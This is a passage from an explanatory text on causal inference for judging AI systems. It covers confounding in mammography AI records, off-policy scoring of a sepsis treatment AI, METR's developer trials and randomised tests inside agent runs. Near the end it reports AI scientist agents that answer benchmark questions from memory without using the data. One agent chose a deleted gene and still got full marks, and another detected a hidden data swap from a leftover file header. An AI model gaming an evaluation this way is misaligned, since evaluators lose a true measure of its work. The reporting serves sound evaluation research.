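| Reader didn't want AI (40%) | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| All examinations | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

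The two assigned arms show that AI detects one more cancer per 1,000 examinations. In the last column, AI seems to detect one fewer, because the detection rate is 6 for examinations with AI and 7 for those without. The selection bias, which nobody can observe in ordinary records, is the difference in the no-AI column between examinations whose readers wanted AI and those whose readers didn't, 5 − 7 = −2.

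The researchers could then apply PRAIM's adjustment to the choice arm and see whether it gives the right answer. This would be a fair test, unlike comparing PRAIM with MASAI, because the radiologists, software and women would be the same on both sides. The trial would also show whether letting radiologists choose finds more or fewer cancers than always using AI. In the example, it finds 0.4 fewer per 1,000.

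Each arm would need nearly 100,000 examinations for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of one cancer per 1,000. Three such arms together would still have fewer examinations than PRAIM. With arms of that size, a selection bias of −2 per 1,000 would be about four times its standard error. The loss from free choice would be much harder to measure, because detecting a difference of 0.4 per 1,000 between two arms would take more than 600,000 examinations in each.

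Radiologists have to see the normal tag for their choices to resemble those in PRAIM, but then even the no-AI readings aren't entirely free of AI, as was true of some of PRAIM's control readings. The trial could show the tag in all three arms, to measure what the rest of the viewer adds, and hide it in a fourth arm, to measure the effect of the tag itself. Radiologists might also learn from the AI and apply what they learn to their other readings. To limit this, the program could assign whole screening sites to an arm for several months at a time, although it would then need more examinations.

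Ciurescu and colleagues propose a trial that randomises screening units in several countries, with one fixed version of the AI and interval cancers as the main outcome. If some units let radiologists choose, the trial could also measure the effect of choice. A programme that only wants cleaner records could start with a much cheaper change and hide the normal tag until the radiologist has committed to a viewer. The tag could then no longer influence the choice, though a busy day still could.

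## Decision systems judged from past records

In the German screening study, radiologists had used the AI on a quarter of a million women, but a hospital considering a new system often has only records of what its doctors did without it. Off-policy evaluation means using such records to estimate how the new system would have performed. A policy is a rule for making a decision from the facts of a case.

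A well-known example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, an infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the program on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, 2018). Every four hours, it sorts a patient into one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations.

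Researchers tested the AI Clinician on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. None of these patients had been treated on its advice. Each survival counted as +100 and each death as −100, with a small discount for later outcomes. The doctors' treatment scored 56.9 and the AI's policy 84.5, which implies that fewer than 9% of patients would die under the AI's policy, about half the 16.4% who died in hospital. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a 2023 paper on how clinicians respond to such advice, repeats a similarly large estimate, that models like the AI Clinician could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

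### How reweighting scores an untried policy

The method behind these scores, importance sampling, weights patients much as Arena weights sessions. Those whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done count most. A patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in their stay:

weight = product of [ P(AI picks the dose given) / P(doctors pick the dose given) ]

Both probabilities depend only on the patient's recorded state, so the method, like any adjustment, needs the records to contain every common cause. But Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that clinicians also act on visual impressions and conversations that are rarely recorded.

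Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half look very ill to the doctor at the bedside. Doctors give a drug to 80% of those who look ill and 20% of those who look well. The drug raises survival by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| | Look ill | Look well | All, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 260 of 400 survive (65%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 355 of 500 (71%) |
| No drug | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

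To score a policy of never giving the drug, we weight each untreated patient by 1/0.5 = 2 and each treated patient by zero. This policy scores 84%, compared with 77.5% for the doctors' own record and 71% for a policy of always giving the drug. The true survival rates would be 75% if no patients received the drug and 80% if all of them did, so the scores rank the three policies in reverse order.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found something similar with Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician. In most of the 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs at all outscored the doctors. Jeter and colleagues concluded that the evaluation was ignoring the hard cases.

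In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the zero-drug score is based only on the healthiest patients, those who never needed a drug. They argued that the AI's own score doesn't have this problem, because the AI recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. The higher recommendations show that the AI isn't simply copying the zero-drug policy, but not that the patients whose doctors agreed with the AI were otherwise like the rest.

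Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and found a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. This is weaker evidence, since they used different patients and their own model. The test on 128 other hospitals guards against a chance result in Boston but not against confounding. Doctors everywhere treat sicker patients more aggressively, so both sets of records would have the same confounding.

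### A score that rests on 25 patients

Because the weights multiply, few patients affect the estimate much. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would match it through 13 decisions in a row. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar sepsis policy on the Boston records and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy of always doing what doctors most often did, the test could have used only 167 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper.

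Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by assuming that the AI follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and does something else 1% of the time, so every patient has some weight. But if that 1% is split evenly among the 24 other dose combinations, a single disagreement still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400, other things being equal.

As further evidence, the AI Clinician's developers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same relationship for their own policy, for one that picks doses at random and for one that never treats anyone. For all three, mortality was lowest where doctors' doses were close to the policy's. Most of the recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses doctors give, so the patients whose doses were far from the recommendation were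 mainly those who got very large doses, and they were the sickest.

Repeated decisions also make confounding worse. In an illustration by Namkoong and colleagues, treatment has no effect and half of all patients do well. Doctors can predict slightly better than chance who will do well, and at each decision they treat 59% of those patients and 41% of the others. After one decision, 59% of treated patients do well. Among patients treated at all of 13 decisions, 99% do well, and reweighting would attribute nearly all of that rate to the treatment.

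Komorowski and colleagues had always said that the AI Clinician needed prospective trials, and in their reply they called it "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. Trials of related treatments give some reason for caution. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, found that starting vasopressors early didn't improve survival in two adequately powered randomised trials. It attributes the disagreement among observational studies largely to confounding by severity. The trials applied the same rule to every patient, so a policy tailored to each patient might still do better.

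OVISS, a later study of the same type as the AI Clinician, used records to learn when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that the survival benefit OVISS estimated is larger than earlier evidence would suggest, since pooled trials of such drugs put the risk of death at 0.95 times the usual level (interval 0.87 to 1.04). *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that may provide randomised evidence about timing, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting vasopressin earlier and later.

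### Adjustment compared with a randomised answer

Researchers can test how well adjustment works by setting aside the control group of a randomised experiment and trying to recover the result from non-randomised data. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986, in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*. An American programme in the 1970s had given temporary jobs to people with poor employment prospects, choosing among eligible applicants at random. Men in the programme later earned $886 a year more than men in the control group.

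LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys. The men in the programme earned $15,578 less than those in one survey and $8,870 less than those in the other. If the true effect was $886, the selection bias was about −$16,500 in the first comparison and −$9,800 in the second. Adjusting for age, schooling and earlier earnings removed much of this bias, but the estimate still depended heavily on the survey and statistical model. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental result by matching on propensity scores in a subset of the data. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that this success depended on which subset they used.

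Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) made a much larger comparison in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*. They used 15 advertising experiments on Facebook with 500 million observations of users. Each experiment randomly assigned which users could be shown the ad. For the observational estimates, they ignored the control group and compared eligible users who saw the ad with eligible users who didn't, adjusting for extensive data on both groups. These estimates often differed greatly from the experimental results.

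*Close Enough?*, a follow-up by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, covered 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 recorded features per user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase due to the ad was 5% in the experiments. The median estimate was 24% with a modern machine-learning adjustment and 64% with propensity-score matching.

The advertising results are probably a better guide to AI systems than LaLonde's, because an advertising platform picks the people it expects to respond, much as a router picks a model for each query. LaLonde's surveys covered men who mostly had steady work, whereas two coding agents in a company's log at least serve the same company. Small effects make the problem worse, because the bias from even a slight difference between the groups can be larger than the effect, and competing agents often differ by only a few points.

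One possible advantage of AI logs is that they could contain all the common causes, if software chose the agent and stored every input it used. If the choice also involved some randomness, adjustment would work, as it does with Arena's recorded probabilities. But Namkoong and colleagues warn that even automated systems at technology firms often depend on features that nobody logs.

A biased estimate can still lead to a good decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025) argue in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* that a company choosing whom to treat needs to know only whose effect exceeds some threshold. Suppose an ad costs $2 per person and earns $1 per person from one group of customers and $4 from another. If confounding inflates the estimated earnings to $1.50 and $9, the company still advertises to the right group. They also show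 that a large confounded dataset can lead to better decisions than a small experiment, whose estimates are noisier. But a biased estimate leads to the right decision only if the bias leaves the effect on the correct side of the threshold. In the log of the two coding agents, the bias turned a 5-point lead into a 19-point deficit.

### Filling in the missing results with the worst and the best

An analyst can calculate the full range of answers that fit the records, as with the Arena users who pressed no button, instead of assuming that the records contain every common cause. Suppose doctors test 400 of 1,000 patients for a disease and find that 120 have it. The share of all patients with the disease is then between 12%, if none of the other 600 has it, and 72%, if all of them do. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in 1990. They require no assumption about why doctors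 tested the people they did, but they are often too wide to be useful.

Now suppose the hospital is considering an algorithm that would also test 400 patients, though not all the same ones.

| Who would test them | Patients | Sick |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and algorithm | 300 | 100 |
| Doctors only | 100 | 20 |
| Algorithm only | 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Neither | 500 | 0 to 500 |

Testing a sick patient is a correct decision, and so is not testing a healthy one. The doctors' accuracy could be anything from 12% to 72%, and the algorithm's from 18% to 78%. Subtracting one range from the other shows that the algorithm could be anywhere from 54 percentage points less accurate than the doctors to 66 points more accurate.

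Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that much of this uncertainty does not affect the comparison. Every sick person among the 500 whom neither the doctors nor the algorithm would test counts as a mistake for both, so the number of these people does not change the difference in accuracy. If u of the 100 patients whom only the algorithm would test are sick, the algorithm makes 2u − 40 more correct decisions per 1,000 than the doctors. Since u is between 0 and 100, the algorithm's accuracy is between 4 percentage points worse and 16 points better.

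The range has shrunk from 120 points to 20 without any new data or assumptions. The algorithm would swap 100 patients, 20 of them sick, for another 100, and it is more accurate if more than 20 of the new patients are sick. The hospital could probably find out by testing a random sample of them.

The gain depends on the measure. If the hospital cares only about the share of tested patients who are sick, the calculation excludes the 500 patients whom neither would test, so there is nothing to cancel.

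Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to about 48,000 synthetic records based on real data from a care programme for high-risk patients. Doctors had decided whom to enrol with help from a risk score, and the proposed policy would use the score alone. The researchers compared how often each policy was right when it decided not to enrol somebody. When they bounded the difference between the policies directly, which gave a narrower range, the score alone did worse than the doctors overall and in every subgroup except white patients under 65. Bounding each policy separately left the overall result undecided. They don't treat these results as a verdict on the real programme. They also had to assume a limit on how strongly unrecorded information had influenced the doctors, because the range tends to be uninformative without one.

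### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

In the invented drug records, 71% of treated patients survived, compared with 84% of untreated patients. An analyst who suspects confounding can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much the doctors' hidden information must have influenced their choices for the drug to be harmless.

Half of the patients got the drug, so the recorded odds of treatment were 1 to 1. Suppose 22.5% of patients would die with or without the drug, and the rest would live either way. If doctors gave the drug to 64% of those who would die and 46% of those who would live, the records would be the same, with 29% of treated patients and 16% of untreated patients dying. The odds of treatment for patients who would die, 64 to 36, are 1.8 times the recorded odds. Analysts write Λ (lambda) for the largest factor by which hidden information may shift the odds in either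 direction, and Λ = 1.8 is the smallest value that can explain away the drug's apparent harm. In the original example, the odds were 4 to 1 for patients who looked ill, so Λ was 4 and the drug could even be beneficial.

Whether 1.8 is large depends on the setting. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) suggests judging this by leaving out one recorded factor at a time and measuring how much the estimated odds of treatment change. On the Boston sepsis records, the odds changed by a factor of less than about 1.4 in 90% of cases and less than about 2.5 in 99%. So a hidden factor as influential as the strongest recorded ones could overturn the drug result. This comparison may understate the influence of hidden factors, because a doctor's overall impression of a patient could easily matter more than any single laboratory value.

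The same paper used Λ to choose treatments that do well in the worst case. Its recommendations shifted from fluids alone towards vasopressors as it allowed for stronger confounding. A hospital could use this to see which recommendations depend on trusting the records, though the paper is explicitly not a medical analysis.

Namkoong and colleagues measure how strongly hidden information affects treatment by comparing two patients with the same record. They write the largest ratio between the patients' treatment odds as Γ (gamma). In the drug example, the odds are 4 for patients who look ill and 1/4 for those who look well, so Γ is 16. They tested their bounds on a sepsis simulator, where the truth is known, by comparing policies that start with and without antibiotics. The conclusion that antibiotics were better held up to Γ = 5.6, but with a cruder method it no longer held at 1.75. These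 tests assumed that hidden information affected only the first decision. When it can affect every decision, they consider the score almost always open to doubt.

### When the model changes after its trial

A randomised trial avoids these problems for the version it tests, but developers keep updating their software, and repeating the trial for every update would be slow and expensive. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) shows how data from an earlier trial can bound the effect of a model that wasn't in it.

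The main example is a program that alerts staff when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. A trial randomly assigns whole hospitals to use the program or not, because alerts about one patient can affect the care of others. The alerts aren't randomised, since random alerts would destroy the staff's trust. The program therefore always alerts for patients above the threshold and never for those below it, so its individual outputs violate positivity, the requirement that every kind of patient has some chance of getting an alert and some chance of not getting one.

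The bounds rest on four assumptions:

- A model affects patients only through its output and its overall performance, which influences how far staff trust it.
- For a given output, better performance never makes a patient's outcome worse.
- One output is neutral. When there is no alert, staff act as they would without the program.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

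Suppose the trial tested an alert threshold of 70, and the developer now has two possible updates that both perform better overall. One alerts above 60 and the other above 80.

| Risk score | Share of patients | Survival without alert | Survival with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 80% | 95% | – |
| 60 to 70 | 10% | 85% | Never observed |
| 70 to 80 | 5% | 75% | 76% |
| Above 80 | 5% | 45% | 64% |

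With the tested model, 91.5% of patients survived. Under the update with a threshold of 80, patients between 70 and 80 get no alert, so their survival rate is known from the hospitals without the program. Patients above 80 still get an alert, now from a better model, so at least 64% of them survive. Overall survival is therefore between 91.45% and 93.25%, which means the update could lower survival by at most 0.05 percentage points and could raise it by up to 1.75.

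For the threshold of 60, nobody has seen what an alert does to patients between 60 and 70, so their survival could be anything from 0% to 100%, and overall survival anything from 83% to 96%. The trial therefore can't show whether this update is better or worse than the original. The update's accuracy can't show this either, because in one of Chen and Oberst's simulations a more accurate model led to worse outcomes.

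A trial that includes two models with different performance can test two of the assumptions. Among patients for whom both models give the same output, those in the better model's hospitals should do at least as well as those in the other model's hospitals. Among patients for whom neither model gives an alert, outcomes should be the same in both sets of hospitals. The second test may reveal whether staff have become complacent and neglect patients without an alert, and so can a comparison with hospitals that have no program. Passing both tests doesn't prove the assumptions, which could still fail for the next update.

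Chen and Oberst therefore recommend trying several models in the original trial. An extra group of hospitals with a threshold of 60 would have filled the gap in the table. The approach suits systems with a few possible outputs, such as alerts or diagnoses. Two versions of a coding agent, however, almost never write the same change, so nearly every task would fall into the "never observed" cell, and the bounds would be close to 0% and 100%.

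## Developer trials in which people avoid working without AI

Trials of AI coding tools soon go out of date because the tools change so quickly, and a new trial comparing work with and without AI needs developers who will give up AI for some of their tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial like this in early 2025. When it tried again later that year, more developers refused to take part, and those who did kept some of their tasks out of the trial, so random assignment couldn't balance those tasks.

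### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the first trial. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each one, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

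Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the imbalance is only weak evidence that tasks have gone missing from one side.

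The raw difference in average times was 34%, not 19%. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the formula

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

Here T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the forecast of the time without AI. The slowdown is e^β − 1, and β was about 0.17. Adjusting for the forecast is safe because the developers made it before the coin flip.

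The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who know large, old projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond that, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger tools available at the end of 2026.

Most developers kept to the rules. Screen recordings showed them using AI on 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Developers didn't get to seven tasks where AI was forbidden and six where it was allowed. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the tasks proved too hard, and told METR that the ban on AI wasn't the reason. But one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such trial, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

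### The follow-up

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, for $50 an hour.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
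| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

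METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The change from +19% to −18% is not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved, because random assignment made the comparison fair only within each trial. Between the two trials, six of the original developers left, the pay fell by two-thirds, and the returning developers may have submitted different kinds of task.

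### Tasks withheld before the coin flip

One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a project has 100 tasks, and ten are like that.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes in familiar code | 60 | 2 | 2.2 |
| New features | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Large rewrites | 10 | 20 | 2 |

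All the tasks together would take 440 hours without AI and 242 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developers withheld the large rewrites, the remaining tasks would take 240 hours without AI and 222 with it, so the trial would measure a saving of about 7.5%. METR's formula gives each task's percentage change equal weight, however long the task is. By that formula, the saving is 23% for all the tasks and 3% for those in the trial.

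The 7.5% is correct for the 90 tasks that the developers submitted, because the coin still divides those tasks fairly. Applying the figure to the whole project would be a mistake.

Developers who refuse to take part have the same effect. If those who gain most from AI refuse, the trial can still accurately measure AI's effect on everyone else.

How much withheld tasks bias the estimate depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. In the first trial, they were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down overall. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but this doesn't show that they knew where AI would help. If they had withheld tasks based on bad guesses, the estimate might have barely changed. By late 2025, though, they had more experience, and a difference as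 large as two hours with AI versus twenty without is hard to misjudge completely.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how large the speed-up could be once the missing tasks and developers are accounted for. METR's data give an overall speed-up of about 6%. With assumptions chosen to favour large benefits, the estimate rises to 20%. The higher figure shows that selection could plausibly hide most of the effect, though it isn't a best guess.

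### Tasks abandoned after the coin flip

If AI made no difference to any task, the tasks developers submitted would take the same time on average in both groups, even if they withheld others. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip is more harmful because it can make AI appear to have an effect when it has none.

Suppose AI has no effect on how long any task takes. Of 100 tasks, 50 take one hour and 50 take five hours, and random assignment puts 25 of each kind in each group. Developers with AI finish all 50 of their tasks, in an average of 3 hours. Developers without AI find the long tasks tedious and abandon five of them. The 45 tasks they finish take an average of 2.78 hours, so AI appears to make tasks take 8% longer.

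Task length is again a hidden common cause. It affects how long a task takes, and among finished tasks it is also linked to whether the developer had AI. Assigning AI by coin flip had removed that link, but developers restored it by abandoning some tasks. Agent Arena has a similar problem with users who don't vote.

Unfinished tasks may have hidden part of any speed-up in METR's follow-up in this way, but METR judged them a less severe problem than the missing developers and the withheld tasks, the two reasons it gave for calling the estimate a likely lower bound.

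### Tasks done with AI against the rules

Developers who ignore their assignment distort the results less if the researchers still compare tasks by random assignment rather than by whether developers used AI. That comparison measures the effect of allowing AI, which is a diluted version of the effect of using it.

In the first trial, developers used AI in about 84% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed and in 6% of those where it wasn't. Random assignment changed whether they used AI in about 78% of tasks. If it affected the time only by changing their use of AI, we can divide β by 0.78, as with an instrumental variable. This raises the estimated slowdown from 19% to about 25%. The 84% leaves out automatic code completion, which developers used on most AI-allowed tasks. Counting it would bring the estimated slowdown closer to 20%.

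Regrouping the tasks by whether developers actually used AI would be a mistake. Developers are probably most tempted to break the no-AI rule when a task is going badly, so regrouping would move hard tasks from the no-AI group to the AI group.

### What other researchers have run into

Researchers outside METR face these problems too. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run trials of how AI affects human performance, in fields such as biology, cybersecurity, education and law. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants, and all but one were randomised trials.

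Recruitment and control groups' use of AI were recurring difficulties in the interviews. One interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug unless the researchers provide it, whereas anyone with an internet connection can probably find an AI model. People in the same office or class may also pass on what they learn from AI, which is a form of interference. Paskov and colleagues don't count how many interviewees met each problem, so the interviews show that these problems occur in many fields but not how often. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before METR's follow-up had produced any results.

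Some of the interviewees' solutions are straightforward, such as lending participants restricted laptops or keeping the two groups apart. Others need more care, because they exclude people from the control group for using AI. Several teams might monitor the group and remove these people, or offer an amnesty after the study and exclude the data of anyone who confesses. But if the 20 weakest people in a control group of 100 secretly use AI, excluding them leaves the 80 strongest, and AI will look less useful than it is. It would be better to keep them in their assigned group and correct for the dilution their AI use causes. An amnesty would still help researchers measure that dilution.

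### Getting people to follow the coin

METR's developers wrote down each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't redefine it afterwards, but they still chose which tasks to submit. Researchers could instead take every issue that was open in a repository on a given date. This would miss some work, since about half the tasks in the first trial weren't formally listed in the repositories. It could also bias a comparison that would have been fair with the other 90 tasks alone, if the list includes the ten large rewrites and developers abandon them whenever they are assigned to work without AI.

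Giving all developers the same task removes their choice of what to work on. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial of GitHub's Copilot, programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with AI were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that the task is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of what the model saw in training.

Counting every assigned task keeps abandoned tasks in the comparison, but those tasks have no completion time. The researchers could instead record whether the developer finished each task within, say, two weeks. In the example where AI saves no time, developers would finish 100% of tasks with AI and 90% without it. This difference is a real effect of allowing AI, because developers gave up less often, but it doesn't measure speed.

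Better pay might persuade more developers to take part and finish what they start. METR believes its pay cut contributed to the problem and is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly at higher rates. But money may not be enough. At $50 an hour, a developer earns $1,000 for a 20-hour task and $100 for a two-hour one, but the developer who mentioned such tasks avoided them anyway. Paskov and colleagues also note that strong incentives to perform well can encourage the control group to cheat, so paying participants to follow the rules would be safer.

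### Randomising people, teams or weeks

METR has also considered randomly assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI. But even fewer people might agree to take part, since they could lose AI for the whole trial instead of for half their tasks.

The estimate would also be less precise. If each developer does m tasks and the intraclass correlation (the measure Russo used for repositories) is ρ, the variance is larger than for independent tasks by a factor of

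1 + (m − 1)ρ

The follow-up had about 14 tasks per developer. If ρ were 0.2, the factor would be 3.6, and 800 tasks would provide about as much information as 222 independent ones.

Assigning whole teams has the same drawback, although it stops colleagues in different groups from sharing AI's work. A trial could also randomly choose the weeks in which a team uses AI and compare the team with itself. But developers could save large rewrites for the AI weeks, which would make those weeks look slow. Longer periods would make it harder to postpone work until an AI period, but would leave fewer periods to compare.

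A company that is introducing a tool in stages could randomize the order in which its teams get it. Everyone would get the tool eventually, so people would have less reason to object. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed sees staged launches as an underused opportunity, because companies often launch products this way anyway.

Without a random order, researchers have to rely on the adoption dates that companies choose. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a firm's work after adoption with the change over the same period in firms that haven't adopted yet. They found that AI raised coding productivity, but that software output rose less, partly because reviewing the code became a bottleneck.

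The method removes the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as one having better engineers, but not the effect of causes that change at the same time as adoption. If firms tend to buy AI tools just as they start an ambitious new project, some of the extra coding will be due to the project.

### Trials in which nobody gives up AI

Researchers can avoid most refusals by offering AI to people who don't yet use it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 with social scientists who hadn't adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to its own agent, Claude Code. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers.

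Many researchers in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 42% of the researchers with free access used it, compared with 35% of the control group. If that 7-point difference explained the whole effect, each additional user would have had to start two extra projects for every one that an average control researcher started, which is implausible. More likely, the offer of free access also changed which AI tools people used, for instance by replacing a chatbot with an agent. Dividing the effect by the difference in use was reasonable for METR's first trial, but it would give a badly inflated estimate here.

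Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents. These researchers produced more research than the non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher, but this may be because productive people adopt new tools sooner. The randomised comparison avoids that problem but excludes the people who were keenest on AI. Regular use of coding agents among the researchers surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026, so non-users are becoming harder to find.

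Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI either. METR (2026) asked technical workers about the speed and the value of their work separately, because finishing a task three times as fast doesn't make the work three times as valuable. But the participants in the first trial thought they had saved 20% of their time when they had lost 19%, so self-reports warrant a lot of caution.

METR's latest approach is to compare two AI models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

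No one in the pilot had to work without AI, and participants could not withhold tasks. The result covers only one task and measures the advantage of one model over another, not of AI over no AI. METR could repeat the comparison for each new model and multiply the speed-ups, assuming they carry over from one task to the next. To express the total as a gain over unaided work, it would still need at least one comparison with people who had no AI.

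## Experiments that randomise events and conditions inside an agent's run

METR's pilot randomly assigned each participant a model. Researchers can also randomise what happens to a single agent while it works, such as where a reward lies in a maze or whether another model checks the agent's next step. These experiments show what an agent's success depends on and when it is worth intervening.

In an early example from DeepMind, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) compared two agents in a simulated T-shaped maze with a floor of grass or sand and a reward at the end of the left or right arm. Agent A trained only in mazes that had sand and a reward on the left, or grass and a reward on the right, while agent B trained on all four combinations. In mazes like the ones A had trained in, both agents reached the reward more than 98% of the time,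 so watching them there did not reveal that they had learned different things.

The rule for building A's mazes was a hidden common cause of the floor and the reward's position. Because the two always matched, an agent that followed the floor looked just like one that followed the reward. The researchers broke the match by deciding at random whether to move the reward to the other arm. B still reached the reward 99.6% of the time, but A reached it only about half the time. When they randomised the floor instead, the floor predicted A's choice of arm about 99% of the time and B's no better than chance.

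Moving the reward shows that A doesn't follow it, but not what A follows instead. In this case the researchers already suspected that A was following the floor, but they warn that identifying the responsible feature can be much harder than discovering the problem.

### Identical records from different AI scientists

AI scientists, agents that analyse a dataset to answer a research question, create a similar ambiguity. When an agent gives the right answer, it may have worked it out from the data or remembered it from training. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that an evaluator who sees only the run on the original data cannot tell which.

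Suppose a dataset shows that gene X marks a certain type of cell, and two agents always run the same commands on it and answer X. If somebody edits the data to point to gene Y, one agent changes its answer to Y and the other still answers X, so only the first agent's answer depends on the data. But their records on the original data are identical, so an evaluator with only the record and the answer key must give both the same score. Repeating the original run wouldn't distinguish them either.

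The proof doesn't apply to an evaluator who can inspect the model's internals, and it doesn't show how often real agents ignore the data. To find out, Zhang and Li edited the data files for 18 multiple-choice biology questions. One version only shuffled and renamed things, one removed the evidence for the answer, and one reversed the evidence so that it supported another option. The edits had to leave no other trace. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

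Agents using Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% without any data. But they met all three of these criteria in only 41% of cases: answering correctly, changing or qualifying the answer when the evidence was removed, and following the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

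Keeping an answer when the data are reversed isn't always a mistake, because a good scientist may distrust data that contradict well-known biology. However, in most runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li also replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The share of runs in which the agent followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents could usually analyse the data when they had no remembered answer to use instead. Eighteen questions are too few to rank the models reliably, but they are enough to show that an agent can be highly accurate without using the data.

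### Why records of interventions mislead

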